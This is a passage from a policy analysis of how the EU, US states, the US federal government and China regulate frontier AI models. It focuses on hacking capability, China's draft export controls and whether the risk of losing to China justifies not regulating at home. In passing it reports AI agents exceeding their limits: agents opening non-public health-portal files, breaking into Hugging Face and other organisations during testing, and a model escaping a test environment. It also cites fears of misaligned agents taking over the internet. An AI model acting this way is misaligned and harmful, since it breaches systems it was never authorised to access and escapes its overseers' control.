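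The Act is most useful against a closed foreign model whose developer wants European customers. It lets the Commission demand a kind of access that American testers cannot get from a Chinese company, and threaten to shut the model out of the European market if the developer refuses. An order shutting out an open-weight model would remove it from European cloud services and from the products of law-abiding companies. Existing copies would keep working, so the order would not affect Vapor Panda.

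### California, New York and a model of 2 × 10^25 operations

Two American states also have laws that could cover foreign developers, but their compute threshold is ten times the EU's. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

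California's SB 53 does not require the developer to be in the state. To enforce it, the state's attorney general would have to sue and a court would have to find that the company had enough of a connection with California. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same compute threshold but a more explicit territorial link, covering frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

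By Epoch AI's estimate, the largest Chinese models took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. The rules would treat such a model very differently:

| Rule | What triggers it | Would it apply at 2 × 10^25 operations? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Yes, at twice the threshold |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | No, at a fifth of the threshold |
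| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations and a link to New York | No, at a fifth of the threshold |
| US executive order of June 2026 | A classified hacking test, if the developer volunteers | Compute is irrelevant |
| US framework of August 2026, as leaked | A closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities, if the developer volunteers | Compute is irrelevant, but open weights are excluded |

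The EU result is uncertain because only the developer knows the true figure, and the presumption would not apply if that figure were less than half the estimate. An open letter to EU leaders in the autumn, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), complained that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

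Staying under a fixed compute threshold also becomes easier as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a model that once took 10^26 operations to train takes 2 × 10^25 after about 18 months. If it falls by a factor of six each year, the same drop takes about 11 months. A later developer can therefore match an earlier American frontier model's abilities without meeting the legal definition of a frontier model.

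Schwab and colleagues run into this problem in their own study. They use the 10^26 threshold to decide which countries have a frontier developer. France and Canada do not qualify because Mistral and Cohere fall below the threshold. By Epoch's estimate, the largest Chinese models would also fall below it, although the study treats China as one of the two countries where developers build most of the strongest models.

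California and New York could lower their thresholds or use a test of hacking ability instead. Either change would bring Chinese models within the definition, but New York would still have to enforce a penalty against a company in Beijing. Both laws would bind an American company that released the same model.

### US federal restrictions on Chinese models

Federal officials already have some powers over foreign technology, though Congress and the agencies designed most of them for other purposes. The Entity List mainly controls what people may export to a listed company. The Commerce Department added Z.ai in January 2025, and the company has since released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Axios reported that Commerce had considered a use of the list that would effectively cut off unlicensed American access to Chinese models. This could disrupt paid services and business partnerships. It is less clear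 how it would stop an American from downloading a public file, since the American sends the developer nothing.

The Commerce Department also has supply-chain rules that let it prohibit dealings in information technology from countries the government considers adversaries. It used them in 2024 to ban sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software in the United States. By August 2026 it had weighed similar restrictions on Chinese AI models, according to Axios. Kaspersky's software was easier to restrict because customers had to buy it and needed regular updates, whereas a downloaded model keeps working without payment or updates.

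Procurement bans are simpler because a government can decide what it buys. Congress barred the Pentagon from using DeepSeek's AI in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, and several states have banned DeepSeek from government devices. These bans protect official data and reduce the government's reliance on Chinese software, but they do not apply to private companies or hackers.

Making hosts liable would have a wider effect, but it remains a proposal. In 2025 the Trump administration considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breaches. Such a rule would give cloud companies a strong reason to test the models and monitor how customers use them. But no host can honestly guarantee that a large model is secure, so some would probably stop offering Chinese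 models. Their customers could then run the weights privately, where nobody would keep logs for the government. Officials also considered an advisory against Chinese models, which would not be binding.

Most of these measures protect Americans who use a Chinese model from hidden flaws, data leaks or dependence on a foreign supplier. They do not address the danger CrowdStrike reported, which is a hacker in China using a model to attack an American company that has never used it.

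### When the foreign developer is American

For most of the world, OpenAI and Anthropic are foreign developers. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September. A developer can run an agent on its own computers in the United States without selling anything in Australia, so rules about the Australian market may not cover what the agent does. Australia was in much the same position as the United States would be with a Chinese agent, though it had the advantage that OpenAI eventually disclosed the incident.

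AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and that Anthropic disclosed its models had hacked three other organisations during testing. The developers still had the models to themselves and had not released them to criminals or published their weights. A review before release would therefore come too late for incidents like these.

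According to Uuk's summary of reporting by Rapporteur, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The EU had a legal basis for asking, because the AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A similar duty would be particularly useful to a country in Australia's position, since officials who know about a breach can at least secure the system and warn the people whose data it holds.

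Few countries without a frontier developer have comparable rules. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 such jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none required developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions concerned what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so officials usually have to wait for harm before they can act. Several countries have set up bodies to test models, but almost none can act on what they find.

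Not everyone agrees that more countries should copy the EU. Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks countries without a frontier developer gain little by trying to control how others build models. He points to the EU's repeated delays and to the political difficulty of enforcing its rules against American companies. He would have these countries regulate how people deploy AI instead. Deployment rules would help with a model that a local bank or hospital uses, but would not have helped with the Medicare portal, where the agent belonged to a foreign developer.

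Views also differ on whether European rules protect anyone outside Europe. One view in the literature that Schwab and colleagues review is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the extra paperwork. The opposing view is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so making a separate version for each market would cost too much. Both could be partly right. A developer can easily give a risk report only to EU regulators, but if it trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, customers in Australia will probably get the same refusals.

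A country that depends on American models also has to consider what it would lose by excluding them. After the June export ban cut off foreign users, French President Emmanuel Macron warned at the G7 summit that an American power to cut off access overnight would hurt European customers as well as the AI companies. A European order to withdraw an American model would cut off many of the same customers. Chinese open-weight models offer some protection against such a shutdown because they are hard to withdraw, but a dangerous model would be hard to withdraw for the same reason.

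## What China requires of its own developers

China can forbid Moonshot or Z.ai to publish a model, which no market state can do. Developers in Beijing are outside American authority, but some of the Chinese rules they face are stricter than anything in US federal law. However, most of the binding rules concern what a model writes for the public and barely address whether it can break into a computer. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls that mention hacking, and by November several developers had begun to limit their models' hacking abilities.

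### Binding rules on public AI services

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023 to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the result as strict content controls and a licensing regime.

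The assessment deals mainly with content. A national standard that supports the Measures lists 31 risks in five groups, including breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination and infringement of people's rights. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions, and reviewers must find at least 90% of the answers they sample acceptable. A model could pass the assessment and still be able to take over a corporate network. The Measures also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China.

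Other binding rules also do not address hacking ability. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has an article on AI, but Mondaq's *China's Revised Cybersecurity Law* (2025) shows that the article lists actions the state will take, such as strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article sets no test for developers to pass. Since August 2026, companies that handle "important data" have had to assess their data security every year. According to The National Law Review's *China Newsletter* (2026), training an AI model can trigger an extra assessment, but the assessors look at how the company protects its data.

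The AI Safety Governance Framework deals with hacking more directly. A national standards committee published the first version in 2024, and version 3.0 followed in September 2026. The 2024 version already listed the use of AI to find vulnerabilities and write malicious code as a risk. But the framework is guidance, so a developer that ignores it does not break the law unless officials write the same demand into a regulation or a mandatory standard. They may be moving in that direction. Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson report that in early November China's top economic planning body said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers.

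### Announcement 48

China's proposal on hacking tools uses trade law. Since 2001 the Ministry of Commerce has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export (prohibited) or may export only with a licence (restricted). In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app's American business. The July 2025 edition added battery manufacturing. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) interprets this as a sign that China was confident it led the world in that field.

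Officials discussed AI models with companies for months before proposing anything. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) describes closed-door talks involving Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) from June onwards. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48 of 2026, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The ministries would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, counts six prohibitions and 17 restrictions among the AI entries.

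**Large models.** One restricted entry covers the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It is at a world-leading level, which the draft defines as the global top ten in public evaluations at the time of export.

"Core technology" includes the weights, important checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for training a model or running it faster.

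The compute condition has no effect for now because no Chinese model is known to have reached 10^26 operations. The size condition already matters, since ChinaTalk counted four recent Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters in October, two of them from Alibaba's Qwen series. The third condition is the hardest to predict because a model can qualify on overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency, and the draft names no official ranking. A model could therefore qualify just because it is cheap and popular, or because it is unusually safe.

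**Training data.** Separate entries cover models that companies train on sensitive Chinese data and then offer as services. The draft would prohibit exports of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category, and restrict exports of those trained on "important data". The restriction would not apply if the important data was lawfully available to the public. It would also not apply if important data made up no more than 0.1% of the total, as long as the developer had taken safety measures, the important data had not substantially improved core research abilities in the field, and the model did not reproduce that data.

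Accounts differ on how these entries fit together. The Straits Times, carrying a Bloomberg report, says the draft restricts models that were trained on important data *and* either have 2 trillion parameters or rank in the top ten. On that reading, Moonshot could freely export a very large model if it had used no important data. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal instead treats the data and size conditions as separate, so a model exempt from one may still meet the other. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and ChinaTalk also treat size as sufficient. This second reading is safer because all three sources worked closely from the draft's entries.

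**Hacking tools.** The draft would prohibit exports of AI technology that generates malicious code, adapts to evade defences and automatically produces variants that detection software misses. The ban would cover only technology that meets certain technical thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI-assisted vulnerability discovery would be restricted, meaning companies would need a licence to export it. The looser control on vulnerability discovery makes sense because defenders also need to find flaws.

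It is less clear whether these entries cover a general-purpose model that is good at hacking. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to consider a technology's design purpose and actual functions as well as its measured performance. An attack tool such as ARTEX easily fits the first entry. A coding model whose hacking skill came from general training, as Anthropic says happened with Mythos Preview, might fall outside that entry if officials give more weight to purpose than to performance.

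Other entries restrict AI agents whose abilities to plan tasks, use tools and work together exceed set levels. Automated intrusions depend on these abilities, though ordinary office software increasingly needs them too.

### Registration and the missing final text

The ministries asked for comments by 15 November and do not appear to have published a final version by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes a proposal, though the law firm seems to have written it while the consultation was open. The thresholds and exemptions could still change.

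One part of the announcement has been binding since 16 October. Until the new catalogue takes effect, a company must register with the Ministry of Commerce before exporting any of the 40 technologies, even if the export had already begun. 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) lists four situations in which this applies:

1. The company transfers ownership of the technology abroad.
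2. It authorises someone abroad to use technology held in China.
3. The owner or controller of the technology becomes a foreign entity.
4. The ministry specifically asks for registration.

Companies decide for themselves whether they are covered. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with such a duty and thinks Beijing is collecting information before deciding what to license. The third situation closely resembles the case of Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, and Chinese authorities had the deal reversed.

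Under the draft, a company that registers does not yet need a licence, but the ministry could still intervene. Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制*, a guide for Chinese manufacturers, explains that the Foreign Trade Law lets the ministry temporarily prohibit or restrict exports of unlisted technology with the State Council's approval. Since 15 September, officials have also been able to bar Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they break technology-export rules in a way that may endanger national industrial or technological security, according to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026).

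### What the exclusions allow

How China treats a restricted model depends almost entirely on how the developer makes it available abroad. According to the Commerce Ministry's published answers, which IT之家 reproduces, the test is whether restricted technology moves out of China. A foreigner can send questions to a model in Beijing and get answers without the model leaving the country.

| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Treatment under the draft |
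|---|---|
| Through an API (programming interface), app or website | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version on a phone or computer | Outside the controls |
| The developer gives a foreign customer the weights | Needs a licence |
| The developer runs it on its own cloud abroad | Needs a licence, which may be automatic |
| The developer publishes the weights | Needs a licence, which may be automatic |
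| The weights are already public | Outside the controls |

An automatic licence is close to a formality. The ministry says companies could usually export as soon as they had filed. It presents this as support for open-source AI, and also promises easier exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes.

These exclusions make the draft weakest on open-weight releases, the kind foreign defenders fear most. Developers cannot take back weights once they publish them, yet the draft would normally approve publication automatically. The controls do not apply to weights that are already public. ChinaTalk notes that this gives developers a reason to rush out large models before the rule becomes final.

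A developer could not get an automatic licence for a model that counted as a malicious-code generator, because that entry is prohibited and, according to Akin, automatic licences are available only for restricted technology. But the exclusion for public technology also covers prohibited entries, so if a developer violated the prohibition by publishing such a model, the catalogue would not stop others from exporting the same files.

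### Two models under the draft

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40% more than the threshold, so it would be a restricted model on size alone. But Moonshot published the weights in July, which puts them outside the controls. The company could also offer K3 through its website without a licence, but it would need one to give a foreign partner unpublished material such as the training code.

If the draft had been in force before K3 came out, Moonshot would have applied for a licence to publish the weights and would probably have received it automatically. The entry on vulnerability discovery would not have changed this, because it only restricts that technology. To prevent the release, officials would have had to classify K3 as malicious-code technology. That would have been hard to justify on the evidence from July, when K3 could attack weakly defended networks but could not take over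 a browser.

A smaller model can be more dangerous than a larger one and still fall outside the size condition. Z.ai claims that its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 matches models with 2.25 to 3 trillion parameters, which the draft would restrict for their size. GLM-5.4's training compute is probably also far below 10^26 operations.

Such a model could still qualify by ranking in the global top ten on a hacking test, if officials accept that test as a public evaluation of a specialised ability. It could also qualify by reaching the benchmarks for vulnerability discovery or malicious code. If it met only the ranking or vulnerability-discovery criteria, it would be restricted, but Z.ai could probably publish the weights with an automatic licence. Only the malicious-code entry would prohibit publication, and it is unclear whether that entry covers general-purpose models.

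That uncertainty may itself influence developers, because a company that expects to publish its next model has good reason to make sure nobody could mistake it for an attack tool.

### What developers had done by November 2026

Several Chinese developers restricted their models. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of Hy4 before releasing it in early November, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, although its earlier models are among the most downloaded in the world. In August, Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3.

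Outsiders can easily confirm that Alibaba has not released the full model's weights, but its reason is harder to judge. Keeping a flagship model closed also lets a company charge for access, so Alibaba might have withheld the weights even if it had no concern about hackers.

The evidence for the reductions at Tencent and Moonshot comes from the companies' own accounts. No public test seems to compare Hy4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro with a version that kept its full hacking ability. Testers could make a comparison for Moonshot by giving K3.1 Pro the tasks that UK AISI and CAISI gave K3. The result would be useful because the companies' recent models have reportedly become worse at attack while getting better at defence, whereas the two abilities improved together in Mythos Preview.

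Independent evidence shows that the review of Z.ai's model changed little. After the review, GLM-5.3 still roughly matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit-building tests, so the published model kept the dangerous skill. The delay was useful because it gave some defenders two extra weeks and a few specific warnings.

Tencent and Moonshot may have made a more lasting change if they removed attack material from the training data. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that this balanced cost and effectiveness well but could not eliminate the risk. A skilled group could probably afford to retrain the model, and a casual criminal might pick another one.

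It is unclear how much Announcement 48 contributed to the restrictions. Ding and Anderson say the restrictions followed the proposal, and the timing fits for Tencent, Moonshot and Alibaba. Z.ai acted two months earlier, though it had been involved in the closed-door talks. The companies also had other reasons to act. CrowdStrike had just tied DeepSeek's models to attacks in 14 countries, and Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at the UK's AISI. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, may also have been sincere when he said in November that models' cyber abilities would become strong enough to do real harm.

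### Safety regulation or protection of assets

The ministry says the AI entries are meant to keep the technology safe and under human control. It warns that non-state actors or "malicious entities" could use AI-generated malicious code against infrastructure, defence and government systems. The prohibition on such code fits that explanation well, because China gains little commercially from refusing to export attack tools and has many networks of its own to protect.

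The rest of the list seems aimed more at protecting valuable industries. Solar cells and gene-therapy platforms have little in common with hacking software, but they are fields in which China is strong. A commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01, *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？*, says that the list marks these technologies as strategic assets and that Chinese policy, once driven by fear of foreign chokepoints, now guards the country's own lead. Analysts in the state-media account *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, from Global Times, speak of keeping core technologies from leaving the country. Ten days after the announcement, the Commerce Ministry proposed sanctions on foreigners who infringe Chinese trade secrets in ways that threaten national interests, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Ministry of Commerce Releases Draft Provisions Targeting Foreign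 Entities* (2026).

The large-model entry also supports the second reading. Training efficiency and worldwide usage are good indicators of a model's commercial value but almost useless for judging its danger. The exclusion for API access also lets the company sell the service while keeping the valuable part, the model itself, in China. Keeping the model on the developer's servers has some safety value, but the draft does not make monitoring for misuse a condition of the exclusion.

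China's generous treatment of open weights is hard to explain as an effort either to prevent misuse or to protect trade secrets. A government worried about misuse would be most careful with releases it cannot reverse, and one guarding trade secrets would hardly approve giving them away automatically. Beijing probably also wants Chinese models to spread. ChinaTalk credits openness with winning Chinese companies global users and trust, and the ministry says open-source AI should be encouraged.

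Chinese leaders may not separate protecting intellectual property from protecting state security. ChinaTalk cites a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security. ChinaTalk treats the frontier-model and chip-design entries as mainly about intellectual property and the cyber entries as mainly about state security. That division fits the text better than either motive alone. Foreign governments can expect Beijing to take the malicious-code entry seriously, but they have less reason to expect it to use the large-model entry to protect their networks.

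### What export control leaves open

The draft would apply only when technology leaves China, so it would not limit what anyone does with a model inside the country. A company there could sell a prohibited malicious-code tool to a domestic customer without an export licence. Chinese criminal law still punishes hackers, but the police would have to find them. The draft would not cover a gang in China that attacked hospitals abroad, because the gang would have exported no AI technology. Vapor Panda's use of DeepSeek raises the same problem, assuming the group operated from China.

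The draft also does not restrict the Chinese state. It addresses non-state actors and malicious entities, and intelligence agencies could keep using the best models available to them. They may even benefit from controls that keep the strongest hacking tools in China. Since 2021, other Chinese rules have required technology companies to report vulnerabilities in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, which gives the government early knowledge of software flaws.

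The catalogue and the 2023 rules on public services also omit internal deployment, a developer's use of a model on its own computers. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 happened during training or testing, before any export or public release. If a Chinese developer's agents escaped in the same way, neither the catalogue nor the 2023 rules would have required anyone to test the model first.

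Foreign defenders would also learn little from the current system. A company that registers an export tells the ministry who will receive the technology, where it is going, what it is for and roughly what it will cost. The required information does not include a test of hacking ability, and the announcement does not oblige the ministry to warn other governments about what it learns.

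## Whether the gap is a reason not to regulate at home

The US government cannot make a developer in Beijing submit a model for testing, and China's own rules barely cover hacking. Some American politicians conclude that the United States should avoid holding back its own developers. Their argument has four steps:

1. Rules at home slow domestic developers down.
2. Developers abroad carry on regardless.
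3. The dangerous capability therefore arrives anyway, in a foreign model.
4. The country that regulated is no safer and has lost its lead.

### Trump and the senators

President Trump has argued along these lines for at least a year. In November 2025 he warned that China could "easily catch" the United States if 50 states each wrote their own AI rules, according to *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (International Business Times UK, 2025). He wanted a single federal standard, so he was objecting to a patchwork of rules more than to regulation itself. His claim was broader by September 2026, when a reporter asked whether the industry should slow down or face regulation and he answered that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026).

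He softened this in a CBS interview in November, after the midterm elections, when he said he didn't "mind guardrails" but rejected rules that would put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* takes its title from another remark in that interview. China does have rules for public AI services, though the remark is closer to the truth about hacking.

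On 19 November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). A day later he announced that he and Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails", though KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details about them. The two statements can be reconciled, because someone who worries about falling behind China can accept limits that slow both countries equally.

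Five Democratic senators made a narrower argument in a letter of 3 August, written after the June export order against Anthropic and after OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, they warned that customers who feared sudden disruptions might "hedge by adopting Chinese or other foreign models instead". The senators objected to unpredictable limits and asked for a statute with public rules, so their letter is a case for clearer regulation and gives little support to opponents of any regulation.

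Price has probably drawn more American companies to Chinese models than fear of disruption has. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, which relays CNBC's reporting, attributes the shift to lower prices and a narrowing gap in performance. The coding-software company Cursor, for example, used Moonshot's Kimi to build its Composer 2 product. Two House committees began investigating such adoption in April, two months before the export order, so the order cannot have started the trend. The order may still have added to the trend, especially among foreign customers, whom it explicitly targeted.

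### How much delay the lead can absorb

Whether a rule costs a country its lead depends on the length of the delay and on how much the foreign developer relies on the domestic one. Let *L* be the number of months by which the foreign developer trails, and *D* the delay that the rule imposes on the domestic developer. Let *s* be the share of that delay that passes on to the foreign developer because it learns from the domestic model. The domestic model then arrives *D* months late and the foreign one *sD* months late, so the remaining lead is

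*L* − (1 − *s*) × *D*

and it disappears when

*D* = *L* / (1 − *s*)

With AISI's estimate of four to seven months for *L*, the results are:

| Domestic delay | Lead left if the follower is independent (*s* = 0) | Lead left if half the delay passes on (*s* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 to 6 months | 3.5 to 6.5 months |
| 3 months | 1 to 4 months | 2.5 to 5.5 months |
| 6 months | From 2 months behind to 1 month ahead | 1 to 4 months |
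| 9 months | 2 to 5 months behind | From half a month behind to 2.5 months ahead |

If the follower is independent, any delay longer than the lag lets it reach the capability first. This would matter a great deal for hacking, because if the follower published its weights, attackers would get the model before any American company had an equivalent one to search for flaws. The competition argument is therefore a serious objection to a long delay imposed only on American developers.

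Nobody has measured *s*, but estimates in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* imply a range. The group, which forecasts AI development, puts the American lead in general capabilities at about four to eight months. But it thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted completely, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. With 12 months in the formula, *s* is between one third and two thirds. The one-year estimate is a judgment that the public evidence on distillation is too thin to confirm. *s* may also be lower for short delays, since a follower can keep learning from models already released.

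Reviewing every new model would shorten the lead only once if the developer could keep training its next model during each review. A 30-day review would delay every release by 30 days, so the lead would fall by one month and stay there. If the developer had to stop work during each review, an independent follower would gain a month with every model and catch up after four to seven of them. Under the leaked terms of the August framework, a company's staff might lose the use of a model during testing. If the developer needs that model to build the next one, the framework could therefore shorten the lead by more than 30 days.

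### Rules that cost little time

Many proposed rules would not delay a release by months. A duty to report incidents applies after something has gone wrong, and officials can test a model while its developer is still preparing it for release. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked the Senate for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits, but not for a pause. An audit could still delay a release, with good reason, if the auditor found something dangerous.

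Security rules could even protect the American lead. According to AI Futures Project, American companies are far from being able to keep a foreign intelligence service out. If China stole a model soon after an American company trained it, the lead would be close to zero, however fast the company had worked. Time spent on security might therefore leave the United States further ahead. Anthropic argues that limited computing power holds Chinese developers back, and that they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in American export controls on chips. The company has a commercial interest in stricter controls, but if it is right, the lead depends on export policy as well as on how strictly Congress regulates American developers.

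Other rules would slow development on purpose. AI Futures Project suggests several, mainly to keep AI from improving itself faster than people can make it safe:

- Companies would have to spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on published safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable.
- Alternatively, they could use AI in their research only if its training had finished at least nine months earlier.
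- As a stopgap, the government could require them to spend all their computing power on customers, which amounts to a pause.

The competition argument applies fully to these proposals, and the group accepts that slowing only American developers could gain a year at most. It argues that the United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking. Officials would need to know the size of the lead fairly exactly to do this in time. AISI's estimate for hacking spans three months, so a rule that looked safe if the lead were at the top of that range could already have used up most of the lead if it were at the bottom.

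### Harm at home, defenders and bargaining

While domestic developers are ahead, only their models have the newest capabilities, so any accident with those capabilities must involve a domestic model. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, and faster progress in Beijing played no part. Ten House members from both parties cited such incidents in September when they asked for legislation. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, they pointed out that OpenAI had failed to notice the breach for about a week. A rule on how companies contain and monitor models during tests might have prevented the attack, though a reporting rule would not have.

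A lead also protects people only if defenders use it, a condition the competition argument leaves out. In April, maintainers had barely begun to patch the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found. A three-month lead in which they have both the model and enough staff to fix its findings could protect more people than a six-month lead in which they have neither.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks that people assert the danger of a Chinese lead more than they demonstrate it. It is unclear which capabilities the lead would have to cover, how long it would have to last, or how a slightly better model would turn into military dominance. There is a partial answer for hacking, where a few months of exclusive access would let a country find flaws in its rivals' networks or repair its own. That is a reason to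 value a lead, but not to pursue one regardless of the risk.

Domestic rules also matter in negotiations. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* reports that 17 senators requested a formal agreement on developing and testing frontier models. An American negotiator who wants China to test models before release is in a weak position if American companies can decline to do the same. Domestic rules would also give auditors practice and show which tests work. A reasonable objection is that a country that restrains itself first gives away something it could have traded. That is a good reason to make burdensome limits conditional on Chinese ones, but not to delay incident reporting, which the United States would want anyway.

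A mathematical model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute helps explain when such bargaining can work. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, describes the model as a race between two players. Each weighs the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI and the chance that the prize does not exist. For some values both players pause, and for others both race. In a third case both would like to pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. In the case closest to the competition argument, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake. The laggard stops sprinting if it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but cutting its chip supply does not stop it. If the model is right, telling Beijing what went wrong at OpenAI might do more for an agreement than another export rule. A bigger prize for the winner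 also leaves less room for agreement, so two governments that both believe "whoever wins AI wins" will find it harder to stop racing.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic had applied the competition argument to itself before Trump's 2026 remarks. The version of its safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped a pledge to pause development if the company was without adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

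The break-even calculation is much less favorable for a company than for a country. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so either company could lose its position by pausing for a few weeks. But Anthropic's nearest rival is also American, and Congress could bind both companies to a common rule so that neither fell behind the other. The nearest competitor outside the rule would then be a Chinese company some months behind. The reasoning that led Anthropic to weaken its promise is therefore a fairly good argument for a domestic law, as long as the delay is much shorter than the foreign lag.

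### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a way out of this problem in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He gives two reasons. AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack showed him what a group of misaligned agents will attempt. He fears that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps:

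1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside experts the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

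Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI soon promised to match it. That step causes little delay, and the limits on pace would apply only when competitors coordinate to slow down too. For China, Amodei describes four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. He also accepts much of the competition argument. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that no slowdown may let China take the lead, and he wants tighter chip controls and measures against model theft and distillation.

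These measures affect the break-even point. Chip controls lengthen the lag, which leaves more room for a delay. A crackdown on distillation should also lengthen the lag, but a developer that no longer learns from American models loses less when those models are delayed.

Critics have raised several objections to the plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Anthropic is winning the race. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the big American companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models take business from them. Anthropic had already called in June for a global mechanism to slow or pause development. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes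 that the company had reportedly filed to go public only days before that call. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times calling the plan an attempt to "curb" China's AI development. Chinese officials could easily read it that way, given Amodei's views on chips.

A commercial motive does not make the warning false, but it is a good reason for someone other than the companies to write the rules. It also matters who pays the evaluators. The New Indian Express points out that a bank examiner works for the regulator, whereas a company invites its own embedded evaluators and keeps a narrow right to redact what they publish.

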